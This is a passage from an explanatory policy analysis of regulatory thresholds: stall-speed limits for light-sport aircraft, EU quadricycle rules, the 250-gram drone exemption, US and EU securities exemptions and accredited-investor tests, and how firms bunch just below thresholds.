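The FAA's 2023 proposal set the stalling-speed limit for aeroplanes at 54 knots, measured with the flaps up. A wing that carries 1,320 pounds at a stalling speed of 45 knots can carry about 1,900 pounds at 54. The FAA expected aeroplanes to reach about 3,000 pounds, which would require a wing roughly 58% larger, or better flaps.

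Accident records supported using stalling speed as the new measure. By 2021, the agency had counted 984 accidents and incidents involving light-sport aircraft. Of these, 501 happened during landing, and only seven of the landing accidents were fatal. Another 164 happened during emergency descents. In a crash landing, the energy in each kilogram of a person's body depends on speed, not on the aircraft's weight. Stalling speed is therefore a better indicator than weight of the danger to the people on board.

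Speed is a poorer measure of the danger to people on the ground, who are exposed to the kinetic energy of the whole aircraft. A 3,000-pound aircraft at 54 knots has about 3.3 times the kinetic energy of a 1,320-pound one at 45 knots.

The evidence for using stalling speed as the measure is also stronger than the evidence for the limit the FAA set. The FAA first chose 54 knots, partly because existing designs showed that it was enough for a four-seat aeroplane. FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Improvements Recreational Aviation* reports that the agency raised the limit after more than 1,300 comments. FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet* gives 61 knots with the flaps down for light-sport aeroplanes, and 59 knots with the flaps up for those that someone with only a sport pilot's licence may fly. Going from 45 to 59 knots raises the energy per kilogram by 72%. The low death toll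 in landing accidents came from aircraft that could land slowly, so it supports using stalling speed as the measure but not raising the limit.

The FAA justified the expansion by pointing to the category's overall safety record. Since 2011, light-sport aeroplanes have had a fatal accident rate between those of amateur-built and ordinary small aeroplanes, as the agency had intended. Differences in pilots and in how they use their aircraft could explain part of that ranking. The agency also hopes that people who would otherwise have built or bought an amateur-built aircraft will choose a light-sport one, which must meet design standards. Accident data cannot yet confirm this, because the new aircraft certification rules took effect only on 24 July 2026, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*.

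The old limit on top speed was harder to justify. In about 20 years, the FAA had found no definitive data linking cruising speed to accidents in these aircraft, and it proposed raising the maximum from 120 to 250 knots. Pilots usually crash these aircraft while landing, when they are flying much more slowly than at cruise, although a faster aircraft does have more energy in the air.

Stalling speed is not a suitable limit for every aircraft. Helicopters can hover, and pilots can land them without engine power by letting the air turn the rotor. When the FAA proposed to admit helicopters and aircraft that take off vertically, it had no equivalent limit for them and asked the public what might restrict their weight. The proposal limited them to two seats, which at least restricts the number of people on board.

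The FAA had already made a similar change for small aircraft that do need a type certificate. Its *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced divisions by weight and engine type with divisions based on performance and risk.

### Quadricycles in the European Union

A quadricycle is a light four-wheeled vehicle that often looks like a small car. EU law does not class it as a car, so the maker can sell it without the crash tests that cars must pass. In some cases the driver does not need a full licence. Light quadricycles are limited to 45 km/h. Heavy ones had no speed limit in 2014, and some could reach 100 km/h, according to Autocar Professional's *Quadricycles fare poorly in Euro NCAP tests*. The current EU regulation limits enclosed heavy quadricycles for passengers to 450 kilograms without batteries, 15 kilowatts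 of power and 90 km/h.

A light, slow vehicle does less damage to whatever it hits, but its occupants are worse off in a collision with something heavier. Suppose a loaded quadricycle of 500 kilograms and a car of 1,500 kilograms meet head-on at 50 km/h each and lock together. The wreck continues at 25 km/h in the car's direction, so the car's velocity changes by 25 km/h and the quadricycle's by 75 km/h. A weight limit also leaves less weight for the structure and airbags that would protect the quadricycle's occupants.

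Euro NCAP, which crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results for consumers, tested four heavy quadricycles in 2014. It crashed each one head-on at 50 km/h and drove a barrier into its side at the same speed. Euro NCAP's *2014 Safety of Quadricycles* (2014) reports that all four had critical safety problems. The organisation called on manufacturers and legislators to ensure a minimum level of crash protection.

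Euro NCAP published results for four more quadricycles on 6 April 2016: the Aixam Crossover GTR, Bajaj Qute, Chatenet CH30 and Microcar M.GO Family. The updated EU regulation had come into force by then, but Euro NCAP's *Quadricycle Safety at a Standstill* (2016) found little improvement and very little safety equipment. The Aixam scored 25% for adult occupant protection (Euro NCAP, *Aixam Crossover GTR*, 2016) and the Microcar 28% (Euro NCAP, *Microcar M.GO Family*, 2016). The Aixam weighed 440 kilograms and could reach 98 km/h. At that speed it has nearly four times the energy it has at 50 km/h.

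These scores are not comparable with the star ratings of cars. *Quadricycle Ratings Explained* says Euro NCAP designed separate tests because it expected every quadricycle to do so badly in the usual ones that better models could not be told from worse. The results are also ten years old, and they describe what happens in a crash rather than how often quadricycles crash. The case for the exemption depends on which vehicle the quadricycle replaces, because it may be safer than a moped but is probably not safer than a small car.

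In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new category for electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, which would still be classed as cars rather than quadricycles. A limit on length restricts the space available to absorb a crash, but a maker can strengthen the body or add airbags without the car losing its place in the category.

### The 250-gram limit for drones

In October 2015 the US government announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. The FAA asked a task force of 25 organisations, among them drone makers, retailers and pilots' associations, which drones to exempt. After three days of meetings in November, the group recommended exempting drones that weigh 250 grams or less, including anything they carry, and the FAA adopted that figure in December.

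FAA Registration Task Force's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out the calculation. It begins with an estimate, originally from a British defence study, that an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person whom it hits on the head. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight. At that point, its energy is

E = m²·g/(ρ·S·C),

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area facing the fall and C is the drag coefficient, which depends on its shape. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With those values, a drone reaches 80 joules at about 245 grams, which the group gave as 250 grams falling at 25 metres per second. Because the mass is squared, a drone of the same size and shape that weighs twice as much hits with four times the energy.

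The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed that the drone fails once every 100 flight hours and flies over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them outdoors and unprotected. Multiplying these figures by the drone's area and the 30% chance of death gives 4.7 deaths per 100 million flight hours. The task force compared this with the rate for general aviation (private and recreational flying), which is roughly a thousand times higher at about 5 per 100,000 hours.

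That comparison does not explain why the limit should be 250 grams. If every strike were fatal, the same formula would give about one death in 6 million hours, a rate still hundreds of times lower than general aviation's. The formula also counts only the drone's own area, and a person seen from above covers several times as much, but correcting this would not close the gap. Some task force members asked why drones should have to be safer than general aviation. Others thought that a 250-gram limit would require toys to be registered and make the register look foolish, and still others wanted no exemption. *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2017) stresses that the task force presented the weight as part of a consensus rather than as a rigorous determination.

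The calculation also left out collisions with aircraft, because the task force had no data on them. In such a collision, the aircraft supplies most of the speed. If a plane flying at 60 metres per second hits a hovering 250-gram drone, the impact energy is 450 joules, more than five times the energy on which the limit was based. Some members argued that small and medium birds rarely cause fatal crashes, although billions of them share the same airspace.

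The group knew that weight was only part of the danger, but it chose weight alone because owners could understand it easily, and it feared that a more complicated test would discourage them from registering. It also agreed that the FAA should not use the figure to decide where drones may fly, unless safety concerns required it. A later FAA committee nevertheless proposed that drones of 250 grams or less could fly over people. *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* says that makers of certain heavier drones would have to certify that the energy of an impact stayed below a set threshold. A heavier drone could qualify if it breaks apart or falls slowly, just as a heavier aeroplane can now qualify if it lands slowly.

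DJI, a Chinese drone maker that had sat on the task force, later sold small camera drones weighing 249 grams, one gram under the limit. UK Drone Map (2026), a hobbyists' website, attributes the popularity of DJI's Mini series to its weight being under the limit. Safety equipment counts toward the weight, as it does for light-sport aircraft, so an owner who adds propeller guards to protect bystanders can push the drone over the limit.

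### Duties on makers and duties on users

Drone owners register after the sale, so registration is not a pre-market duty. The weight limit still affects what companies make, because buyers prefer a drone they don't have to register.

| Limit | Duty that it removes | Who would otherwise bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling speed of US light-sport aeroplanes | Type and production certificates | Maker |
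| Weight, speed and power of EU quadricycles | Crash tests for cars | Maker |
| 250 grams for hobby drones in the US | Registration | Owner |
| 100 grams for drones in the UK | Theory test | Person flying |

The UK lowered its weight limit for the theory test from 250 to 100 grams on 1 January 2026. The test is free and online, and people who pass it receive a Flyer ID. *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), explains that the CAA wanted people who fly some of the most popular drones to learn the safety rules. That reason concerns how people fly, whereas the American limit came from an estimate of how hard a falling drone hits. On the task force's formula, a 100-gram drone of the same size and shape would hit with about 13 joules, so that estimate would not justify the British limit.

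According to the CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, a separate registration, the Operator ID, is required from 100 grams for drones with a camera and from 250 grams for those without. A camera hardly changes the force of an impact, but it makes the drone more of a threat to privacy. Makers must put a mark showing the drone's class on any new model they bring to the UK market from 2026, even a very light one, but they can continue to sell older models without the mark.

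### When weight is a good measure

Weight limits work better for drones than for aeroplanes or quadricycles because drones have nobody on board. Extra weight makes a falling drone more dangerous to the people below. In a vehicle with people inside, extra weight can also endanger others, but it can protect the occupants by allowing a stronger structure, so a weight limit can make the vehicle less safe for them. For aeroplanes, a limit on stalling speed avoids much of this conflict because a slower landing is safer for everyone.

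Regulators can measure all these properties on the finished product, but some can change after the sale. An owner can remove a device that limits a vehicle's speed, and a pilot who overloads an aeroplane by 10% raises its stalling speed by about 5%. Regulators therefore need rules on use as well as design.

The physical relationship does not change with prices or technology. A 250-gram drone of a given shape falls as hard in 2026 as it did in 2015, and an aeroplane that touches down at 50 knots has the same energy per kilogram as it did in 2004. But what engineers can fit within a limit does change. In 2015, members of the task force worried that a 250-gram limit would bring toys under the rules. Ten years later, the same limit let people fly some of Britain's most popular drones without taking the theory test.

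## Limits on money raised and on who may invest

Before a public sale of shares or bonds, a company files a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the business, its managers and its risks, and includes audited accounts. SEC staff can ask for corrections, and the company cannot complete any sales until the statement takes effect. The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed enough, but does not judge whether the investment is a good one. In the European Union, a national regulator must approve a prospectus before the company publishes it.

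Both systems exempt small offerings, and both exempt offerings to wealthy or expert buyers. The two exemptions rest on different premises.

A small offering can do only limited harm, because investors who buy shares cannot lose more than the money raised. Tonnage and vehicle counts do not cap harm in this way. But the cost of registration varies little with the size of the offering. Suppose registration costs $2 million, investors in unregistered offerings lose 10% of their money to fraud and misleading claims, and registration would prevent 40% of those losses. It would then save investors 4 cents per dollar raised and pay for itself only on offerings above $50 million.

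A rule about who may buy changes r in the break-even formula, the share of harm that a review prevents. If the buyers can demand a company's accounts and value its shares themselves, registration prevents little harm, so r is small. In the example, if r falls from 40% to 1%, the break-even point rises from $50 million to $2 billion. An exemption for such buyers therefore needs no cap on the money raised. Its supporters also argue that wealthy people can afford to lose what they invest, though being able to afford a loss doesn't make it less likely.

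### Caps on the money raised

The United States has several exemptions for small offerings. Under Rule 504, a company can raise up to $10 million in 12 months without registering with the SEC. Under Regulation Crowdfunding, it can raise up to $5 million in 12 months from the public through an approved website, if it files a short disclosure document. Companies raised $1.5 billion in 9,461 crowdfunding offerings between 2016 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* (2026). The average offering raised about $160,000, far too little to pay for registration.

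The crowdfunding rules also cap the total an ordinary investor can put into such offerings each year, in proportion to income or wealth. This cap protects the individual, while a cap on the size of an offering limits only the total loss.

EU law exempts offers below a certain size from the requirement to publish a prospectus, and this threshold has changed several times. The Prospectus Regulation of 2017 exempted offers below €1 million and let each country raise the threshold to as much as €8 million. The Listing Act, adopted in 2024, replaced this range with a general threshold of €12 million and let countries choose €5 million instead. The change, which took effect on 5 June 2026, was meant to make the rules simpler and more uniform, but a company raising €8 million still needs a prospectus in some countries and not in others. A country can also require a shorter document for exempt offers.

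The counting rule adds together an issuer's exempt offers across the EU over 12 months. A company that raises €7 million in March and wants another €6 million in October would pass €12 million and need a prospectus. If it waits until the following April, the first offer no longer counts. A company that raises just under €12 million each year could collect nearly €60 million in five years without publishing a prospectus.

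EU law has separate exemptions for offers made only to professional investors, to fewer than 150 non-professional investors in each country, or to buyers who each pay at least €100,000. The €100,000 minimum keeps out most small savers without anyone having to check their wealth, but it also encourages keen buyers to risk more.

### From "fend for themselves" to a sum of money

The US Securities Act of 1933 exempted sales that did not involve a public offering, but did not define the term. Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and cereals, relied on this exemption to sell shares to its employees, including clerks and bakery foremen. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can "fend for themselves", and that these employees did not have the kind of information a registration statement would contain.

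Sellers still had to guess how the courts would apply this test. The SEC did not write its first rule on the question, Rule 146, until 1974, according to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Under that rule, a seller had to judge each buyer's knowledge or ability to bear the risk. In 1982 the SEC replaced it with Rule 506, part of a set of exemptions called Regulation D. The new rule relies mainly on sums of money. A person qualified as an "accredited investor" by earning more than $200,000 a year or having a net worth above $1 million.

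The SEC did not base these levels on evidence about which investors understood what they were buying. It first proposed a net worth of $750,000. Some commenters asked it to exclude homes and cars, but for simplicity it counted all assets and raised the level to $1 million. The original rule also accredited anyone who bought at least $150,000 of securities, if the price was no more than 20% of the buyer's net worth. That test limited how much of their wealth these buyers could lose in one offering, but the SEC dropped it in 1988.

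*Review of the Accredited Investor Definition Under Dodd-Frank* (Guarcini and Levin, 2024) explains the two ways companies can now use Rule 506. Under Rule 506(b), a company can sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 non-accredited investors, who must understand investments well enough, alone or with an adviser, to judge the offering. It cannot advertise. Under Rule 506(c), a company can advertise but must sell only to accredited investors and take reasonable steps to verify that they qualify. Neither version limits the amount raised. The company must send the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. Buyers cannot freely resell the securities.

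### What the 1982 sums are worth now

The SEC has never adjusted the levels for inflation. The consumer price index rose from an average of 96.5 in 1982 (US Inflation Calculator) to 337.5 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026), so prices were about three and a half times their 1982 average.

| Test | Level | Year set | Equivalent in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
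| Individual income | $200,000 | 1982 | $700,000 |
| Joint income of a couple | $300,000 | 1988 | $856,000 |
| Net worth | $1 million | 1982 | $3.5 million |

A person with $1 million today has the buying power of someone with $286,000 in 1982, far too little to pass the original test.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to review the accredited-investor definition every four years. In the latest review, SEC staff estimated that 1.51 million households qualified in 1983, or 1.8% of the total, and 24.3 million in 2022, or 18.5%. Cooley PubCo (2023) reports that the 2022 figure would have been 8.5 million, or 6.5%, if the thresholds had been adjusted for inflation. So about 12 of the 16.7 percentage points of growth came from inflation, and the rest mainly from higher real incomes and wealth. The staff expected about 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds stayed fixed.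 Their report projected that nearly half would qualify within 20 years, according to Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag*.

Congress tightened the net worth test once, when the Dodd-Frank Act excluded the value of a person's main home. The SEC rewrote its rule to match in 2011. This slowed the rise in the number of households that qualified but did not stop it. In 2013 Congress's audit agency, GAO, calculated that raising the net worth threshold to about $2.3 million to adjust for inflation would cut the number of qualifying households from 8.5 million to 3.7 million. An association of angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups, told GAO that the association would oppose a higher threshold because fewer people could invest.

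SEC staff recommended indexing the levels to inflation in 2015, but the SEC did not index them when it revised the definition in 2020. Two commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, objected in a statement on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that the agency readily adjusted other thresholds for inflation. Others opposed an increase because incomes of $200,000 are much rarer in some regions than in others, and because past discrimination has left some groups with less wealth. In 2022 the SEC's small-business committee recommended keeping the current levels and considering indexing them from then on.

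### Who qualifies

SEC economists also surveyed 6,392 individuals in January 2024. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) estimated from this survey that 12.6% of individuals qualified. This is lower than the 18.5% figure for households partly because household data can combine the earnings of people who would not qualify separately. For example, four members of a household who each earn $75,000 have a combined income of $300,000, but none of them is accredited on income.

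In the survey, 9.7% of individuals qualified as accredited investors on net worth, 2.8% on personal income and 2.8% on joint income, with some overlap. Of the accredited investors, 45% were 60 or older and only 30% had a household income of $200,000 or more. Many appear to have substantial savings and ordinary incomes, and some of them will live on those savings in retirement. If retirement accounts were excluded from net worth, the share qualifying on that test would fall from 9.7% to 6.3%.

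In 1982, many workers relied on pensions that their employers managed, which usually did not count towards personal net worth. Many workers now have their own retirement accounts, which do count, and must choose the investments themselves. A household can therefore pass the net-worth test with no more to live on in old age than an earlier household that failed it.

The survey also tested what people knew. Accredited investors did better than other investors, but the differences were modest.

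| | Accredited investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund questions correct, out of 11 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Basic financial questions correct, out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Probability questions correct, out of 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Use a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Someone has persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Wealthier people do know more on average, but accredited investors answered only about half of the questions on mutual funds correctly, and mutual funds are simpler than most private offerings. The last row is an imperfect measure of fraud, because some people may have been thinking of a safe bank deposit, and because wealthier and older people have had more chances to receive such an offer. Even so, it does not support the premise that accredited investors are better at avoiding bad offers.

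SEC staff admitted in the 2023 review that they had little information about accredited investors' financial sophistication. They also did not know how often companies gave investors the information they needed, or whether richer investors could bargain for more of it.

### Licences and an exam

Some critics of the money tests want to let more investors in. Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, asked in February 2026 why the law should exclude a finance professor who earns $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit wealth are better qualified. The SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) had already let the agency accredit holders of particular professional credentials, beginning with three licences for people who sell securities or advise on them, known as Series 7, 65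 and 82.

On 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on accrediting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners and two other groups of licence holders. It also proposed accrediting anyone who passes a new exam, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, would write.

The SEC's potential accredited investor exam would be open to anyone aged 18 or older and would have about 75 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour time limit, according to Mondaq's *SEC Advances “Responsible Retailization” Through A Potential Accredited Investor Exam* (2026). Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026) adds that it would cost around $100 and that a pass would last ten years. Someone who failed could try again after 30 days, or after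 180 days if they had failed three times in two years.

An exam measures knowledge more directly than wealth does, but it does not show whether a person can afford a loss. An 18-year-old who passed could put all of a $20,000 inheritance into one start-up. Brookings' *Revising the definition of an accredited investor for individuals* proposes to address this by capping what people may invest at 10% of their net worth. Law firms' published descriptions of the SEC's exam proposal include no comparable limit.

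The SEC has reported no evidence that the 2020 licences caused problems for investors, according to National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* (2026). But few people qualified through them. In the 2024 survey, 1.7% of respondents said they held one, and Carman and colleagues suspect that some were mistaken. The industry registration figures they cite imply well under 1% of adults. Licence holders also work in finance, so their experience is weak evidence of how members of the public who pass a general exam would fare. In its *Accredited Investor Comment Letter* (2020), NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, called accreditation by testing "deeply flawed" and accused the SEC of expanding private markets without adding any protection.

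The new routes would supplement the money tests, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026). If wealth is a poor guide to knowledge, though, the money tests admit wealthy people who don't understand the investments as well as excluding less wealthy people who do. The proposals would correct only the second mistake. They could also affect more than private offerings, because the SEC has separately proposed letting investment advisers charge accredited investors performance fees. Someone who passed the exam would then also lose the protection against those fees, which currently has a much higher wealth cut-off.

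Congress is considering similar changes. The INVEST Act, which the House passed by 302 votes to 123, would accredit people with relevant professional knowledge and require the SEC to set up an exam. It would also adjust the financial thresholds for inflation every five years, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*. If the adjustments start from the current levels, they will stop inflation from eroding the thresholds further but will not reverse the past 40 years of erosion. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, the bill had not advanced and the Senate's banking committee had competing priorities.

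### Counting holders of record

Another American threshold applies to companies that have already sold their shares. In 1964, Congress added Section 12(g) to the Securities Exchange Act. It required companies with 500 or more "holders of record" and more than a set amount of assets, now $10 million, to publish regular accounts even if they had never made a public offering. The rule indirectly limits Regulation D, since a company that keeps selling shares privately will eventually have too many holders to avoid public reporting.

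A holder of record is a person or institution named on the company's list of shareholders. In 1964 many investors were on that list themselves. Most now hold their shares through a broker, which counts as one holder under the rule even if 10,000 of its customers own the stock. A fund also counts as one holder, however many people have invested in it.

Facebook approached the limit of 500 holders while it was still private. In January 2011, Goldman Sachs planned to collect up to $1.5 billion from its clients in a vehicle that would buy Facebook shares and count as a single holder. The SEC can count the people behind such a holder if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement exists mainly to evade the rule. Private offerings could not then be advertised, and the plan attracted so much publicity that Goldman withdrew the offer from American clients and sold only to clients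 abroad. Facebook said it expected to pass the limit that year in any case and to begin reporting by April 2012. It went public in May 2012.

A month before the listing, Congress raised the limit in the JOBS Act. A company now has to report once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. Because a fund counts as one holder, a company with 1,999 holders could have money from nearly 200,000 people if each holder were a fund with 100 investors.

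The 2012 change also tied this threshold to the definition of an accredited investor. As inflation makes more people accredited, fewer of a company's shareholders count towards the limit of 500, so the reporting duty weakens without any change to section 12(g).

### The size of the exempt market

Exempt offerings have become a main source of capital. The SEC estimated that in 2019 issuers raised $2.7 trillion in exempt offerings and $1.2 trillion in registered ones. In 2025, issuers raised $2.4 trillion in 34,553 offerings under Regulation D alone.

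From 2009 to 2022, operating companies made 66% of Regulation D offerings but raised only 14% of the $19.8 trillion total. Private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, raised the rest. The average offering raised about $12 million for a company and $143 million for a fund. Issuers reported about 9.6 million investors, or roughly $2 million per investor, so most of the money must have come from institutions and very rich people rather than from households near the threshold. Only about 27,900 of the investors were not accredited. Rule 506(b) allows up to 35 non-accredited investors in an offering, but companies rarely include any.

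Supporters of wider access point out that the number of listed American companies has halved since the mid-1990s. About 81% of companies with revenue above $100 million are now private, according to research that the Congressional Research Service cites, so people who can buy only listed shares cannot invest in a large part of the economy. But easier private fundraising is one reason companies stay private. The finance researchers Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa found in 2020 that a 1996 law overriding state review of many private offerings helped start-ups raise money from investors in other states and contributed to the fall in stock market listings. If so, the exemption that helped companies raise money has also reduced the public's choice of investments.

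### Fraud and returns

The fraud at Theranos, a blood-testing company, shows how the assumptions about buyers can fail. The company raised more than $700 million privately, including about $150 million from the Walton family, more than $120 million from Rupert Murdoch and $100 million from the DeVos family. These investors could afford to lose the money and to pay for any investigation they wanted, but they invested without seeing audited accounts. In 2022, a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

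GPB Capital, a New York firm, raised more than $1.7 billion under Regulation D, mostly for funds that bought car dealerships. In 2021 the SEC accused it of paying investors "returns" out of their own money. Many of those investors could not easily bear a loss. The agency counted as many as 17,000 retail investors, about 4,000 of them elderly, with an average investment of roughly $100,000. In 2024 a jury convicted the firm's founder of fraud. Registration would not have ruled out the fraud, but it would have required audited accounts before the sale.

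Nobody has good data on how common such cases are, because companies do not have to report how an exempt offering turned out. Form D records the sale and the number of investors. In 2013 the SEC proposed requiring companies to file another notice when an offering ended, but never adopted the change. That notice would not have shown whether investors made money either.

The evidence on returns is partial and comes mostly from successful or experienced investors. Robert Wiltbank and Warren Boeker surveyed more than 500 American angel investors in 2007 and found an average return of 2.6 times the money invested. But 52% of the investments lost money, and 7% produced three-quarters of the total gains. Most of the investors they approached did not respond, and those who had lost heavily may have been less willing to. A 2020 study by Ludovic Phalippou of Oxford found that private equity funds,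 which mainly serve institutions, had done about as well as the stock market since 2006, after fees.

With returns this uneven, an investor needs many holdings to have a fair chance of owning one of the few big successes. An institution can spread its money over a hundred companies. A household that barely meets the $1 million test might afford three or four investments at $50,000 each, possibly in companies that professional funds have turned down. A cap on the share of wealth each person can invest would make losses easier to bear, but it would leave such a household with even fewer holdings unless it invested through a fund.

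## How firms stay under a threshold

A producer can avoid a pre-market duty by making less of the product, redesigning it, splitting the activity into parts, or misreporting the quantity the threshold is based on. For example, if a new chemical needs a full review above 10,000 kilograms a year, a company that could sell 18,000 might make only 10,000.

| Response | What the company does | Is it lawful? | Does it defeat the rule's purpose? |
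|---|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Sells 10,000 kg | Yes | Not usually, because total exposure stays within the limit |
| Redesigning | Sells 10,000 kg of a version nearly twice as strong | Yes | Only if the measure falls and the risk does not |
| Splitting | Sells 9,000 kg through each of two subsidiaries | Yes, unless the counting rule adds them together | Yes |
| Misreporting | Sells 18,000 kg and reports 9,900 | No | Yes |

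Redesigning a product to stay under a threshold is harmless when the threshold measures something closely tied to the risk. Trimming a drone to 249 grams, for example, reduces the danger that the weight limit addresses. But a stronger chemical sold in smaller quantities may do as much harm as before. Misreporting does additional damage because regulators rely on the same records to detect other problems. The invented patient names on some of the New England Compounding Center's orders made bulk production look like individual prescriptions.

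### The bunching model

A firm near a threshold compares the cost of complying with the profit it would lose by staying small. Let T be the threshold, q the output the firm would choose if there were no threshold, m its profit per unit and F the cost of complying. The firm stays at T if

m(q − T) < F,

so firms that want to produce anything from T up to T + F/m bunch at T.

With a threshold of 10,000 kilograms, a profit of $20 per kilogram and a compliance cost of $100,000, a firm has to make 5,000 kilograms above the threshold to recover the cost of complying. A firm that wants to make between 10,000 and 15,000 kilograms therefore earns more by stopping at 10,000. If it wants to make 12,000, for example, it gives up $40,000 of profit to save $100,000. A firm that wants to make 18,000 would have to give up $160,000, so it complies. As a result, no firm should end up making between 10,000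 and 15,000 kilograms.

The formula assumes that every kilogram is equally profitable. In practice the last few usually earn the least, because the firm has to pay overtime to make them or cut its price to sell them. If profit fell steadily from $20 on the first kilogram above the threshold to nothing on the last, the firm would lose an average of only $10 for each kilogram it gave up, and firms that would otherwise make up to 20,000 kilograms would bunch at the threshold.

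In Kaplow's model, bunching reduces exposure but can still increase harm. Suppose 100 firms want to make amounts spread evenly between 10,000 and 15,000 kilograms, and a review would prevent 40% of the harm. If they all comply, they sell 1.25 million kilograms, which do as much harm as 750,000 unreviewed kilograms. If they all avoid review by limiting output to 10,000 kilograms each, they sell 1 million unreviewed kilograms, which do a third more harm. Bunching saves the firms $10 million in compliance costs but loses them $5 million in profit. Ignoring buyers' losses, society is worse off if each unreviewed kilogram does more than $20 of expected harm.

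Graded duties narrow the range of firms that bunch at each step. Suppose $40,000 of tests fall due at 10,000 kilograms and the other $60,000 at 30,000. Firms that want to make between 10,000 and 12,000 kilograms bunch at the first step, and firms that want to make between 30,000 and 33,000 bunch at the second. The two ranges still add up to 5,000 kilograms, but no firm gives up more than 3,000 kilograms of output, and fewer firms are usually in the higher range.

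If the cost rises gradually above the threshold, a firm has no jump to avoid. Suppose a firm pays $5 for each kilogram above 10,000 until it has paid $100,000. Every extra kilogram still earns it $15, so it has no reason to stop at the threshold. A regulator can charge a fee this way, but testing duties have to come in steps because a laboratory cannot run a tenth of a cancer study.

### How economists estimate bunching

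Economists cannot observe what each firm would have produced without the threshold, so they estimate it from firms whose output is further from the threshold.

1. They sort firms into narrow bands of output and count the firms in each band.
2. They leave out the bands near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the other counts, and extend the curve across the gap.
3. They subtract the number of firms the curve predicts just below the threshold from the number actually there. The difference is the excess.
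4. They divide the excess by the predicted number of firms per unit of output. The result is the width of the range from which the extra firms came.

Suppose the curve predicts 20 firms in each band of 500 kilograms, or 0.04 firms per kilogram, and the band just below 10,000 kilograms contains 220. Dividing the excess of 200 firms by 0.04 gives 5,000 kilograms. If firms earn $20 per kilogram, the duty must cost them about $100,000. Economists can therefore estimate a compliance cost from what firms do rather than what they tell researchers.

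Some firms stay just above the threshold even though they would earn more below it, perhaps because they have contracts to fill or have not noticed the rule. If half the firms in the example did this, the excess would be only 100 and the calculation would give 2,500 kilograms. In a 2013 study of income tax in Pakistan, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem corrected for this by counting the taxpayers who stayed in income ranges where they would have been better off earning slightly less.

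Part of an excess in the curve at 10,000 kilograms may come from people's preference for round numbers rather than from the law. Data from before and after a change in the threshold help to separate the two causes.

An excess of firms just below a threshold also does not show how they got there. French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees. In 2010 Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, of the French statistical office, found a clear excess of firms with 49 employees in the headcounts that firms reported for tax purposes, but a much weaker one in payroll records. Much of the apparent bunching therefore probably came from how firms counted their staff.

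The method can miss splitting. A company that divides 18,000 kilograms between two subsidiaries appears in the data as two producers of 9,000 kilograms each, some distance from the threshold. A firm that drops the product does not appear at all. Finding no excess of producers just below the threshold therefore does not prove that nobody is avoiding the duty, and even a large excess does not show how much harm resulted.

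### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets fuel-economy targets for cars in steps by weight, with easier targets for heavier cars. A maker whose car is slightly too light for the next step can therefore get an easier target by adding weight. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), compared the positions of these steps with the weights of new cars sold between 2001 and 2013.

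The cars clustered at weights just above the steps. When the steps changed in 2009, the clusters moved with them, which would not have happened if makers simply preferred certain weights. Ito and Sallee estimated that makers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of cars.

The makers broke no rule, but the extra weight worked against the policy because heavier cars burn more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to the people they hit, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimated that the added weight cost Japan about $1 billion a year in safety.

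### Companies that kept their public float below $75 million

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, imposed a costly duty on listed companies. They had to assess their own safeguards against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor had to check the assessment. The SEC applied this duty from late 2004 to companies with a public float of at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed it for smaller ones. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, executives and other insiders.

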